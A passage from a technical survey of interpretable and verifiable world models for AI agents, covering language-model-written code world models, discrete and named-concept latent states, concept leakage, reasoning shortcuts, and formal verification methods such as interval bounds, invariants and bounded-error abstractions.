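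The program was written from the rules, while the network had to infer them from examples. Schwoebel and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the 7B model was given only 1,000 transitions and no rules. Its programs got 43% of test transitions right for both ordinary and large values, while the network, trained on the same transitions, got 40% right for ordinary values and 0% for large ones. This suggests that nearly all of the program's advantage on ordinary values came from having the rules, but it kept an advantage on large values without them, probably because a formula in code applies to numbers of any size.

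Planning with the code scored 7.5 points in the software world, the same as planning with the true rules. Planning with the language model's direct predictions scored zero, while random actions scored 3.8. The zero may be partly because the software treated replies it could not read as predictions of no change.

The researchers built all three worlds themselves, and each had few enough rules to suit the method. Most of the eleven researchers work for companies, six of them at Quome, which publishes the software they tested. A 7B model's failure to predict steps directly is weak evidence of how the best language models of 2026 would perform.

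### Limits of the language and limits of the search

Python can express any computation that a neural network performs, if only by listing the network's weights and doing the same arithmetic, but nobody could read such a program. Python's usefulness for writing readable world models therefore depends on whether a short, readable program exists for the same computation. If one exists and the method fails to find it, the failure is due to the search rather than to Python.

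Interacting rules mostly cause search failures, in which a correct program exists but the language model doesn't find it. Schwoebel and colleagues had the 7B model write programs for worlds with more and more rules. Accuracy fell from 100% with 4 rules to 53% with 8, 25% with 12 and 15% with 16. A correct program always existed, because the researchers had written the rules. One also existed for gin rummy, since researchers already had working code for the game. The limit also depends on the language model, as Gemini's nearly perfect programs for backgammon and generalized chess show.

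Splitting a program into parts makes the search easier, as it did for Cranmer and colleagues' formulas. Suppose a program has 16 rules and a language model gets each one right 90% of the time. The model would get all 16 right in one attempt only 19% of the time, so it would write about 86 rules on average to produce a correct program. If it could test each rule separately and rewrite only the wrong ones, it would write about 18. This is a reason to use many small programs, as PoE-World and OneLife do, but splitting helps less when rules interact too closely to test separately.

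Sometimes the recordings do not contain enough information to identify a rule. One rule in the software world adds a quarter of the technical debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs. If the debt never goes above 3 in the recordings, the rule has no effect, and a program without it passes every test. In the test without written rules, a 30B model did no better than the 7B model, which suggests that the recordings were the problem. An agent that chose actions to distinguish between 108 candidate rules found the true one after about 11 steps on average, while random play never found it in two of the five cases.

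A program can also represent hidden state, using variables for cards that nobody has seen, but learning how those variables behave is difficult. When Lehrach and colleagues left the hidden cards and the opponents' actions out of the recordings, the programs for a bargaining game passed every test on the recorded games but only 67% of the tests on new games.

Noise can also make the synthesis loop reject correct code. If customers arrive at random 30% of the time, even a perfect program cannot predict each arrival, so it will fail a test that requires an exact match. Lehrach and colleagues avoided this by treating chance as another player whose dice rolls and deals appear in the recordings. Once the roll is known, the rest of the transition is deterministic. This does not work if the source of the randomness cannot be observed, so OneLife and PoE-World assign probabilities to possible outcomes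 instead.

Nobody can write down the rules for some dynamics, such as a crowd's reaction to a fire alarm, so a language model has to find them in the data. PoE-World's formula could still combine rough rules such as "people move towards the nearest exit", but the quality of those rules would limit its predictions, because adjusting their weights cannot add a pattern that none of them describes.

A short program for raw perception may not exist, in which case the limit lies in the programming language as well as in the search for programs. All the systems above that model video games or board games in code start from symbols rather than images. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct an object detector by hand for each Atari game, which is why they tested only two. Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter to output its state as text.

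*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns programs from pairs of raw observations. It explains the change between the two observations as a sequence of operations from a learned list. The program shows which operations the system used and in what order, but not what any of them does, because the operations have no names and a neural network carries them out.

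## Neural world models with discrete codes or named concepts

A code world model usually needs symbols as its input. A neural world model can learn directly from images, but its states have no assigned meaning. Researchers have built several designs between these extremes. Their states range from free vectors, which carry the least meaning, through discrete codes without names and binary codes that a planner can search, to concepts that people named before training, which carry the most.

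### Free vectors

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) learns a continuous state from pixels. According to *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026), its training reduces the squared distance between the vector the model predicts and the encoding of the actual next image.

With this objective alone, the encoder could make every prediction right by giving every image the same vector, but the vectors would then contain no information. LeWorldModel therefore adds a penalty that prevents this collapse.

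*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) also plans with latent vectors and has no decoder. It controls simulated robots, and one agent with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks. It learns to predict rewards as well as the next vector, so its vectors have to keep whatever information the rewards depend on. But neither system's training ties a particular number in the vector to a particular fact about the world.

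Success at a task doesn't show that such a vector tracks the world correctly, either. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested three latent world models on control tasks and measured the accuracy of their internal dynamics separately from their rewards. Models that earned high rewards did not always have accurate dynamics, especially when they learned from pixels.

### Training a discrete code

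Gradient descent requires that a small change in a weight produce a small change in the output. Rounding breaks this. Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, convert each number $x$ from the encoder into one of $L$ levels (for odd $L$) by

$$u=\lfloor L/2\rfloor\tanh(x),\qquad c=\operatorname{round}(u).$$

With five levels, $x=0.6$ gives $u=1.07$ and $c=1$. Changing $x$ to 0.61 still gives $c=1$, so the gradient is zero and the encoder would never learn.

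The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which replaces the rounding step with

$$c=u+\operatorname{sg}\big(\operatorname{round}(u)-u\big).$$

The function sg leaves its argument unchanged, but gradient descent treats the result as a constant. When the network computes its output, the two copies of $u$ cancel and leave the rounded value. When it computes gradients, only the first $u$ contributes, as if there had been no rounding.

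Suppose the right code is 2 and the loss is $(c-2)^2$. The true gradient with respect to $x$ is zero, but the straight-through gradient is about −2.85. With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises $x$ to 0.88, where the code is still 1. The second raises it to 1.08, which gives $u=1.59$ and the correct code. The straight-through gradient did not match the true effect of small changes in $x$, but it pointed in a useful direction.

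*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method in DreamerV3. For each discrete variable, the encoder computes a probability for every value and then draws one value at random according to those probabilities. If the probabilities are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), for example, the model might draw the second value and pass on the vector (0, 1, 0). During training, the gradient flows back as though the model had passed on the probabilities themselves. The model also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the probabilities so that none reaches zero. DreamerV2 had already replaced the continuous random variables of the first Dreamer with discrete ones, which improved its performance on Atari games, according to *MuDreamer* (2024).

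### Why a discrete state can still be unreadable

A latent state with 32 variables, each with 32 possible values, has $32^{32}=2^{160}$ possible states, or about $1.5\times10^{48}$, and none of them has a name. The state in Scannell and colleagues' world model consists of 512 codes, each with 15 possible values, which makes about $10^{602}$ combinations.

A person could name the 1,024 individual values instead of the combinations, but this works only if each value means the same thing everywhere, and training does not guarantee that. For example, suppose a world has a key and a door, and the model stores two bits. The first is 1 if the agent has the key. The second is 1 if exactly one of "the agent has the key" and "the door is open" is true, so a 1 in the second bit means the door is open when the agent lacks the key and closed when the agent has it.

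| Key | Door | Code |
|---|---|---|
| no | closed | 00 |
| no | open | 01 |
| yes | closed | 11 |
| yes | open | 10 |

Each situation has its own code, so a world model could make perfect predictions from these codes. But when the second bit is 1, the door is open if the agent has no key and closed if it has one, which means neither "door open" nor "door closed" is a suitable name for that bit.

These models are also less discrete than their codes suggest. DreamerV3 combines its discrete code with a continuous recurrent vector, and its policy uses both. In the model of Scannell and colleagues, the planner uses a probability-weighted average of the possible next codes. If the codes 0 and 0.5 are equally likely, the average is 0.25, which is not one of the five levels. Scannell and colleagues found that this worked well, probably because the codes are ordered, so the average falls between neighbouring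 values. However, rounding no longer removes small errors after each step of such a rollout.

Discrete codes may still make it easier to attach meanings in other ways. Mao and colleagues compared continuous and discrete latents in models that also received rough sensor estimates during training. A two-stage design with discrete codes produced the most physically plausible states. In this design, one network compressed the image and another then estimated quantities such as position.

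### Binary codes that a planner can search

A search algorithm needs to recognize states it has already visited, or it may explore them repeatedly. This is easy when states are encoded as bits, because two states are the same if all their bits match. With real-valued vectors, the same state might be encoded as (0.501, 0.220) on one visit and (0.502, 0.219) on the next, so the algorithm needs a separate rule for when two vectors are close enough to count as equal.

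Latplan learns rules for planning from image transitions that carry no action labels. According to *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (Bizzaro and Serafini, 2026), it produces a propositional action model, meaning a set of rules about which bits an action requires and which it changes. One such rule might read:

```
action 17
  requires:  bit 3 on, bit 8 off
  effect:    bit 3 off, bit 9 on
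```

A person can follow this rule exactly and check within seconds whether it applies to a state. But someone who wants to change how doors work can't tell whether action 17 involves doors.

DeepCubeAI also learns discrete states and searches them with a heuristic that guides it towards the goal. Both systems learn by reconstructing their observations. Bizzaro and Serafini instead learn bit vectors by predicting the next state, with penalties that shape the code and without rewards or a particular goal. Andreoni and colleagues point out that the variables in all three systems have no predefined meaning. An analyst has to work out their meaning afterwards, for instance by training a probe, a simple model that predicts known facts about the world from the latent state.

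A bit also has to stay the same when nothing relevant changes. If a passing shadow flipped one bit, the planner would treat the same room as two different states, and a rule that required the bit's original value would stop applying.

### Comparisons of discrete and continuous states

Discrete states have often led to better predictions in controlled experiments, although researchers explain the advantage differently. Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early test in small grid worlds. They trained encoders with different kinds of output, then trained a world model on each. The training data were a million transitions from random walks. They measured accuracy by comparing where a policy took the agent in the real environment and in the model's 30-step rollouts.

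Meyer and colleagues found that discrete and continuous world models did equally well in an empty room. In a harder environment, the agent had to pick up a key and open a door. The continuous models often failed to predict these two events, which were rare in the training data because each could happen only once per episode. The difference disappeared when the researchers made the world models larger. So the continuous states contained the necessary information, but a small network had more trouble using it.

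They also compared two ways of writing the same discrete codes and concluded that the advantage probably came from using one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, rather than from discreteness itself.

Scannell and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about one-hot vectors in robot control. A one-hot code places every pair of values equally far apart, so an arm angle of 10° is no closer to 20° than to 90°. Scannell and colleagues instead used codes that keep values in order along several dimensions. When they replaced these codes with one-hot vectors throughout the model, it did not learn the tasks at all. The two results may differ because doors and keys are distinct categories, whereas joint angles lie on a scale, but neither experiment tested this.

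In a comparison of latent states, the discrete versions needed less experience to learn than the continuous ones. The best version predicted a probability for each possible next code and sampled from these probabilities during training. Replacing the sampling with a single fixed prediction reduced the benefit, even though the environments were deterministic. Adding randomness to continuous states helped on some tasks, but the resulting models did much worse on a set of robot manipulation tasks.

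Scannell and colleagues' complete system only roughly matched TD-MPC2, which has a continuous state, although TD-MPC2 improved when they gave it the discrete state. Both systems outperformed DreamerV3, which has discrete codes. They attribute DreamerV3's weakness on these tasks to its training to reconstruct observations. The type of state is therefore one of several design choices that affect performance, and it may not be the most important.

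In *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026) compared categorical and continuous predictions rather than latent states. They trained small transformers on a simplified Pac-Man game with an 8 × 8 grid and three randomly moving ghosts. For each 2 × 2 patch of the grid, the categorical models chose one of 2,401 symbols, and the continuous models generated the colours as real numbers. The researchers knew the game's rules, so they could check whether every predicted move was legal.

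All the models learned the deterministic parts of the game almost perfectly, and most of the differences between them came from the ghosts. One categorical model completed about 86% of 64-step rollouts without an illegal move after a fifth of the largest training budget. The continuous models did worse at every budget, although one slowly narrowed the gap.

Small errors building up over a rollout probably don't explain this result, because Parisot and colleagues changed each generated pixel to the nearest legal colour before feeding it back, which removed small errors from the continuous models' output too. A likelier explanation is that ghosts have several possible next positions. If a ghost can go left or right, an imperfect continuous model may produce a faint ghost in both cells. Changing those pixels to the nearest legal colour could delete the ghost or duplicate it.

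The best scores for legal moves came from models that always chose the most probable symbol, but this method can hide errors in the predicted probabilities. If the ghost goes left half the time and right half the time, a model that always moves it left makes only legal moves but is badly wrong about the probabilities. Parisot and colleagues measured this error using total variation, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The always-left model would score 0.5.

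| Model, at the largest training budget | Total variation |
|---|---|
| Categorical, patch by patch, sampled | 0.30 |
| Continuous, patch by patch | 0.33 |
| Continuous, whole frame | 0.34 |
| Categorical, whole frame, sampled | 0.67 |

Even a perfect model would score above zero on this measure, because the researchers estimated each distribution from 32 samples. Both continuous models scored far better than one of the categorical models, although they made more illegal moves.

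In a three-dimensional maze, categorical models again did better with little training, and continuous models nearly caught up after more training. Parisot and colleagues also cite a study of driving scenes in which continuous prediction worked better. Discrete states and predictions thus seem most useful when the network is small or has had little training, but these advantages don't make the states easier for a person to read.

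### Concepts named before training

Andreoni and colleagues' Concept-Grounded World Models use concepts that are named before training begins. In Two Rooms, one of their two games, an agent has to step on a button to open a door and then reach a goal in the other room without touching lava. The state contains a truth value between 0 and 1 for each of six concepts (agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door) in each cell of a 9 × 15 grid, or 810 named values in total. For example, a value of 0.98 for lava means that the model treats that cell as almost certainly lava.

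A small neural network computes these numbers from the image. The transition function has no learned parameters and simply applies rules that the researchers wrote in temporal logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". In plain words, some typical formulas are:

```
if the agent is in cell (1,2), the action is right,
   and cell (1,3) has no wall:
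       next, the agent is in cell (1,3)

always:      the agent and a wall are not both in cell (1,2)

eventually:  the agent is at the goal
```

The last formula is true of some games and false of others. For each training game, the model receives three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent eventually reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether the door opened. It receives no labels for what is in the individual images.

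Because the truth values can lie between 0 and 1, the logical operators are computed with arithmetic. One version computes "$a$ and $b$" as $ab$, "$a$ or $b$" as $a+b-ab$, and "not $a$" as $1-a$. If the agent is in cell (1,2) to degree 0.9, the action is certainly "right", and there is a wall in cell (1,3) to degree 0.2, then this rule places the agent in cell (1,3) to degree 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72. Another version, named after Kurt Gödel, takes the smallest value for "and" and the largest for "or", which gives 0.8 in this example.

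Training adjusts the encoder so that the formulas match the three labels, the general rules hold, and each predicted state agrees with the encoding of the next image. Gradients can flow through the rules because the rules consist of ordinary arithmetic. Another term keeps the truth values away from 0 and 1 early in training, since the encoder might otherwise settle on a wrong interpretation.

An encoder can satisfy an "if" rule simply by making its condition false. Suppose the rule is that if the agent moves right but stays where it is, then the cell to its right is a wall. The encoder could satisfy this rule by learning to recognize walls, or by never detecting an agent. To prevent the second outcome, Andreoni and colleagues stop gradients from changing the condition, so that training can only change the conclusion.

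Both safeguards were necessary. The researchers compared the encoder's output with the true concepts using the F1 score, which is 1 when the encoder finds every concept present and reports no others. In Two Rooms, the full method scored 1.00 with 3,200 training games and 0.98 with 50. Removing the term that delays firm answers lowered the 3,200-game score to 0.63, and removing the block on gradients lowered it to 0.25. A rival method with the same rules and labels scored 0.78.

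### Planning by gradient

The model plans using a table of numbers that records how strongly each action applies at each step. It predicts the resulting states, computes the truth value of "eventually, the agent is at the goal", and adjusts the table to increase that value.

Suppose the goal is two cells to the right and the agent has exactly two steps. If "right" has degree $r_1$ at the first step and $r_2$ at the second, the product version gives the goal a truth value of $r_1r_2$, which is 0.25 when both degrees are 0.5. Increasing either degree increases the value, so gradient ascent pushes both towards 1. The agent then takes the action with the highest degree at each step.

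Such a search can get stuck, so the planner works on 128 plans at once and adds random noise at every update. Planning worked best with Gödel's version of "and" and "or", but the encoder did not learn the concepts when Andreoni and colleagues trained it that way. With Gödel's version, the gradient reaches only the smallest or largest value in each formula, which gives the encoder little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained with products and planned with Gödel's version, using the same rules for both.

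The table compares the model with a version of LeWorldModel that also received rewards and used gradients to plan. It shows the share of test levels each model solved.

| Test | Concept-Grounded World Model | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms, with a button and door but no lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms, with a changed door rule | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 actions | 100% | 69.1% |
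| Ice Slider, shortest possible plan only | 100% | 3.6% |

Under the changed rule, the door opens and closes at every step once the agent has pressed the button, and crushes any agent in the doorway when it closes. The encoder needed no further training because doors looked the same as before. Most of the model's remaining failures in Two Rooms were on levels that required long plans.

### What the comparison leaves open

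The result for the changed door is weak evidence of how well either model learns dynamics. Andreoni and colleagues gave their model the new door rule and complete rules for everything else, while LeWorldModel still used the dynamics it had learned from the old door, without retraining on the new one. The experiment does show that someone who knows the new rules can update a model with named concepts by replacing its old rules, whereas LeWorldModel has no comparable place to enter them.

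The advantage appeared only when the models predicted ahead. On single images, a linear probe that Andreoni and colleagues trained to read the six concepts from LeWorldModel's vectors was as accurate as their own encoder. After 40 predicted steps, the probe's F1 score for the concepts that move or change (the agent and the door) had fallen to 0.86, or to 0.57 if LeWorldModel had trained on only 50 games. With the exact rules, the corresponding scores were 1.00 and 0.98.

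To isolate the contribution of the named concepts, researchers could test a hybrid that uses a probe to turn LeWorldModel's encoding of the first image into those concepts, then applies the same handwritten rules. I would expect it to plan about as well. But it would need labelled images to train the probe, whereas Andreoni and colleagues' method learned the names from the rules and three labels per game.

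They did make several changes in LeWorldModel's favour. It received a reward signal at every step and a new observation of the game every five actions, and it trained for about four times as many steps. They also gave it a separate vector for each grid cell. With LeWorldModel's original single vector, the probe could hardly locate the agent or the door after ten imagined steps.

Both games are deterministic and fully visible, and the encoder processes each cell of a known grid separately. The method would need considerable changes to work with images from a kitchen camera, where objects overlap and nobody has a complete set of rules.

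### Leakage: when a value carries more than its name

A named concept can mislead a reader even if it is always correct, because its soft truth value can carry information other than the concept it names. This is called concept leakage. A leaky concept resembles the graded variables that recurrent networks develop without being designed to, except that its name gives people a reason to trust it.

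Suppose a model has a single named concept, `door_open`, and a neural network uses it to predict whether the agent can unlock a second door. That depends on whether the agent has a key, for which the model has no concept. Training might produce these values:

| Situation | `door_open` | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| closed, no key | 0.05 | 0 |
| closed, has key | 0.15 | 0 |
| open, no key | 0.85 | 1 |
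| open, has key | 0.95 | 1 |

The concept's value is correct in every case when rounded to 0 or 1. But the second network can also learn to infer from the exact value whether the agent has the key. If a person changes 0.05 to 0.95 to test what would happen if the first door were open, the second network also infers that the agent has the key, and the model wrongly predicts that the agent can unlock the second door.

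Rounding is a simple test for this problem. If the four situations are equally common, the second network is right every time with the exact values but only half the time with the rounded ones. Rounding throughout training would prevent this kind of leakage, but the model would then need another concept for the key.

Concept-Grounded World Models are partly protected because their fixed rules cannot learn to decode the extra digits. Andreoni and colleagues suggest adding learned continuous parts to handle what the rules do not cover. Those parts could learn to use the extra information, so the concepts would need to be tested again.

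### Reasoning shortcuts: when the rules hold but the names are wrong

In a reasoning shortcut, the encoder satisfies all the rules and labels but attaches the names to the wrong things. Suppose a simplified game has one orange lava cell and one green goal cell. The game ends if the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. The model has a rule for each case, and the only label records whether the game ended.

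| | Intended names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Green cell | goal | lava |
| Orange cell | lava | goal |
| Agent enters green cell | game ends | game ends |
| Agent enters orange cell | game ends | game ends |

Both sets of names fit every training game perfectly, so training doesn't favour the correct one. If the encoder learns the swapped names, a planner that tries to reach the "goal" will send the agent into the lava. The plan will also look safe, because the imagined agent never touches anything called lava. Rounding the truth values doesn't help, since they may all be exactly 0 or 1 already.

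Andreoni and colleagues avoid this shortcut by labelling separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it stepped on lava. Their rules also include the known effects of each action. In ten Ice Slider runs without the term that delays firm answers, seven satisfied the rules, and all seven had the right concepts. The other three got stuck without satisfying the rules. So in this game, with complete rules, the failures came from training, not shortcuts. Andreoni and colleagues warn that shortcuts may appear if a model knows only some of the rules, which is the usual situation outside a designed game.

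A few labelled images can reveal a shortcut that checking against the rules would never find. In the simplified game, labelling the orange cell in one image would be enough to tell the two sets of names apart. With more concepts, a person has to notice which pairs the rules don't distinguish, and each of those pairs needs some evidence to tell its members apart.

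## Verifiability: what can be proved about a world model

Verification means proving that a model satisfies a stated property on every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs tried, so a model that passes every test can still fail on an untested input.

A person need not understand a model to prove something about it. For example, renaming the counting program's variables to `v1` and `v2` makes it harder to read, but any proof about the program still works. A model can also be easy to read and still have properties that nobody has proved. The rule "halve an even number, but triple an odd number and add 1" takes 7 to 22, then to 11 and 34, and eventually down to 1. The rule is easy to follow, but mathematicians have spent more than 80 years looking for a proof that every positive whole number reaches 1.

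A proof about a model also does not show that the model matches the world. A computer could prove that an agent in the faulty corridor program reaches the goal without the key. The proof would be valid, but the same plan would fail in the real corridor.

### Checking every state of the counting program

The Up-Down program has only 42 states, so a computer can check all of them. Suppose we want to prove that the count always stays between 0 and 20. If any token may arrive in any state, the check fails, because a demonstration token at count 20 raises the count to 21 and a response token at count 0 lowers it to −1. Both cases are counterexamples.

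Neither case occurs in the task, where a sequence has between 1 and 20 demonstrations and ends when the responses match them. Under these assumptions, only 60 transitions remain: 20 for demonstration tokens, 20 for the trigger and 20 for responses. None of them takes the count out of range. Since every legal sequence consists of these transitions, this proves that the count stays in range, but only for sequences that satisfy the assumptions.

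We can also prove that the program always produces the right number of responses. Let $d$ be the number of demonstrations so far and $r$ the number of responses. At the start, the count and both numbers are 0, so count = $d-r$. A demonstration adds 1 to both sides, the trigger changes neither, and a response subtracts 1 from both, so the equation always holds. The program predicts the end marker only when the count is 0 in the response phase, so $d=r$ at that point.

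An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. This invariant doesn't require an upper limit on the number of objects, so the same three short checks work for 20 objects or a million.

### State explosion

An 8 × 8 grid with six true-or-false facts about each cell, such as whether it contains lava, has 384 facts and $2^{384}$ possible states, or about $4\times10^{115}$. At a billion states per second, checking them all would take about $10^{99}$ years. Each additional fact doubles the number of states, a problem known as state explosion.

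A model checker is a program that searches a model's states for violations of a property. The simplest way to keep the search manageable is to visit only the states that can occur. If the walls, lava, button and goal never move, and the level has one agent and one door, there are at most 64 × 2 = 128 such states.

This doesn't help if the 384 facts are lamps, each with its own switch, because every combination of on and off can then occur. But a model checker can work with formulas instead of individual states. The formula "lamp 1 is off" describes $2^{383}$ states at once. If only switch 1 affects lamp 1, a single calculation on this formula proves that pressing any other switch in any of those states leaves lamp 1 off. Burch and colleagues used such formulas in 1990 to check models with more than $10^{20}$ states.

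Some sets of states have no short formula. For instance, Bryant proved in 1991 that binary decision diagrams, a common way to store these formulas, grow exponentially when they represent multiplication of two binary numbers. This method can therefore be impractical for a world model that multiplies many of its variables, even if the model's code is only a few lines long.

Another approach is to leave out variables that don't affect the property. If the door depends only on the button, a proof about the door can leave out the lava. The separation that makes a program safe to edit also makes it easier to verify. A model checker can also limit its search to, say, the first 20 steps. This is a good way to find faults, but it can't rule out faults in later steps.

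Verification tools for ordinary software use similar methods. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th annual competition for these tools, which also tests programs that check the evidence verifiers produce for their results. But language models usually write code world models in Python, so anyone using these tools might first have to translate the model.

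### Bounds on a neural network

Even a neural network with only two real-valued units has too many possible states to list. Verification tools therefore calculate with ranges of numbers. Many of these tools are designed for networks that use the function ReLU(x), which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network has two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x), and its output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, interval bounds give each unit a range of 0 to 1. Two numbers in that range can differ by anything from −1 to 1, so that is the bound on the output.

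The bound is correct but loose, because the calculation does not account for both units receiving the same x. If we wanted to prove that the output stays below 0.1, this method would fail even though the property is true. It would not find a counterexample either, so the result would be "unknown".

Tighter methods record how each unit depends on x. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is just x, so the output is x − x = 0, which is exact. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the function has a bend at 0 and no single straight line describes it. A tool can instead enclose it between two lines:

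$$\frac{x}{2}\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\;\le\;\frac{x+1}{2}.$$

The lines are always 0.5 apart, so the output must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The tool can tighten this bound by splitting the range at 0. Both units are 0 when x is negative and both equal x when it is positive, so the output is 0 in either case.

Splitting can become very slow, since each unit whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

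The result concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The proof did not require knowing what the 300 units represented.

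An annual competition compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's aim as an objective comparison of the tools' scalability and speed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covered eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. Participants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final tests.

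The largest networks in the competition have been far bigger than the aircraft networks. The 2022 benchmarks included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But a proof about a larger network does not necessarily cover more. For an image classifier, the property to be proved is typically that no small change to the pixels of a particular photograph changes the label, so a proof covers only that photograph and slight variations of it. Nobody can write down the set of all photographs of a cup, so nobody can state, let alone prove, that the classifier recognises every one of them.

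It is also hard to state the property to be proved about a neural world model. A proof that a robot never hits a person has to refer to where the robot and the person are, and a latent state has no assigned meaning. Named concepts provide the necessary terms, but if the encoder attaches a name to the wrong thing, the proof will be about that thing instead.

### Why bounds loosen over a rollout

In a rollout, the loose range from one step becomes the input range for the next. Suppose a transition function turns the state $(x, y)$ by 45° at every step:

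$$x' = 0.707\,(x-y),\qquad y' = 0.707\,(x+y).$$

If both numbers start between −0.01 and 0.01, neither can ever exceed about 0.0141, because turning never changes the distance from the origin. But at each step, interval bounds enclose the turned square in a new upright square 1.41 times as wide. After 20 steps, they give a range of −10.24 to 10.24, more than 700 times too wide. The model predicts every step perfectly, so all the looseness comes from the method of proof, not from the compounding error described in the first section.

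A tool can avoid redrawing the square by analysing all 20 steps as one network. But a transition function with 1,000 units then becomes a network with 20,000, and the number of cases may grow very large.

A better solution is to find a quantity that controls the whole rollout. Here $x^2+y^2$ works, because

$$x'^2+y'^2=\tfrac12(x-y)^2+\tfrac12(x+y)^2=x^2+y^2 .$$

The sum starts at no more than 0.0002 and never changes, so neither number can exceed √0.0002, or about 0.0141. Checking a single step proves this bound for rollouts of any length, as the invariant did for the counting program.

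For a trained network, nobody knows such a quantity in advance. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, recommends neural certificates, which are quantities of this kind learned by a second neural network. Finding a certificate can take a lot of computation, but checking it takes much less. The check must still cover every state in a region, so it faces the same difficulties as other neural verification, but only over one step.

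### What "verified" means for generated code

People also use "verified" for code world models that have passed a set of checks. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it has the required form and runs on sample states without breaking any declared invariants. A second language model may also review it. They state that these checks do not prove the program matches the true dynamics.

In one experiment, a language model with 3 billion parameters wrote programs that all passed the checks, although none of them was right on every branch of the rules. Still, the checks raised accuracy on a set of test cases by 24 percentage points compared with accepting programs without checking them.

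The corridor program shows how a wrong rule can pass verification. Suppose we declare that the agent's position must always be between 0 and 4. The faulty program satisfies this invariant. We could catch the fault by also declaring that the agent has the key whenever the door is open, but we would already have to know the rule about the key to write that invariant.

A proof could cover all possible states instead of a sample. If someone wrote the corridor's rules in a formal language, a tool could compare the program with them on all 44 transitions. This would rule out mistakes in the program, but not mistakes in the rules themselves. If the language model had only recordings to work from, there would be no written rules to compare the program with. Test cases, invariants and complete rules give very different assurance, so it matters which of them a "verified" program has been checked against.

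A similar caution applies to programs that researchers extract from networks, such as the addition program that MIPS produced. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark explains that this program was proved correct using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof system. The proof covers only the Python program, so someone who used the original network instead would also need a proof that the two always agree.

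### A symbolic abstraction with a bounded error

A symbolic model that is easy to verify may be too simple to predict well, and a neural model with better predictions may be too large to verify. One compromise is to prove a property of the symbolic model, then limit how far the neural model can depart from the symbolic one. This requires a function $\phi$ that converts each neural state $s$ into a symbolic state $\phi(s)$.

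Sometimes the network and the program never disagree. For example, a neural counter might pull its state towards one of 42 points, one for each state of the Up-Down program. Neighbouring counts are 0.05 apart, so the regions within 0.01 of each point do not overlap. If a tool proves, for each of the 60 legal transitions, that every neural state within 0.01 of the old point moves to within 0.01 of the correct new point, the network must follow the program forever, and proofs about the program also apply to the network. In that case the program is a sound abstraction of the network, meaning that every step the network takes corresponds to a step the program allows.

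More often, the models agree only approximately. Let $N(s,a)$ be the neural model's probabilities for the next symbolic state after action $a$, and let $A(\phi(s),a)$ be the symbolic model's probabilities. Suppose their total variation, the measure used earlier for the Pac-Man ghosts, is never more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(N(s,a),\,A(\phi(s),a)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

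If $P_N$ and $P_A$ are the two models' probabilities of violating the property within $h$ steps, then

$$|P_N-P_A|\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^h\;\le\;h\,\varepsilon .$$

We can pair the random draws of the two models so that they disagree with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If they agree at all $h$ steps, either both models violate the property or neither does.

For example, suppose a model checker proves that the symbolic model has at most a 1% chance of a collision within 20 steps. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the neural model's chance is at most 3%. Over 500 steps, the two models' chances could differ by as much as 39 percentage points, so the guarantee would be almost useless.

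The bound assumes that both models start in the same symbolic state, that the agent chooses its actions using only the symbols, and that the property can be expressed in those symbols. Most importantly, $\varepsilon$ must hold for every state and action. Suppose one route makes up 1% of the training data and the symbolic model is completely wrong about it. The average error could be 1%, but a bound based on that average would be useless to a planner that chose that route.

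Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, discusses the same problem for the gap between a learned world model and its real environment. In his example, a warehouse robot trains mostly in the main corridor, and its model might predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the robot never encountered the forklifts there. Existing estimates of the model's error tend to be too cautious, and they assume that the data stay the same or that the agent has explored everywhere.

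Delgrange proposes updating the estimate as the robot gathers data and treating the shortcut as uncertified until then. This is a research agenda that has not yet been tested in a working system. A proof that relies on two approximations must also include the error from both. If the neural model differs from the world by at most $\delta$ per step, the total bound becomes $h(\varepsilon+\delta)$.

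### Guaranteed Safe AI

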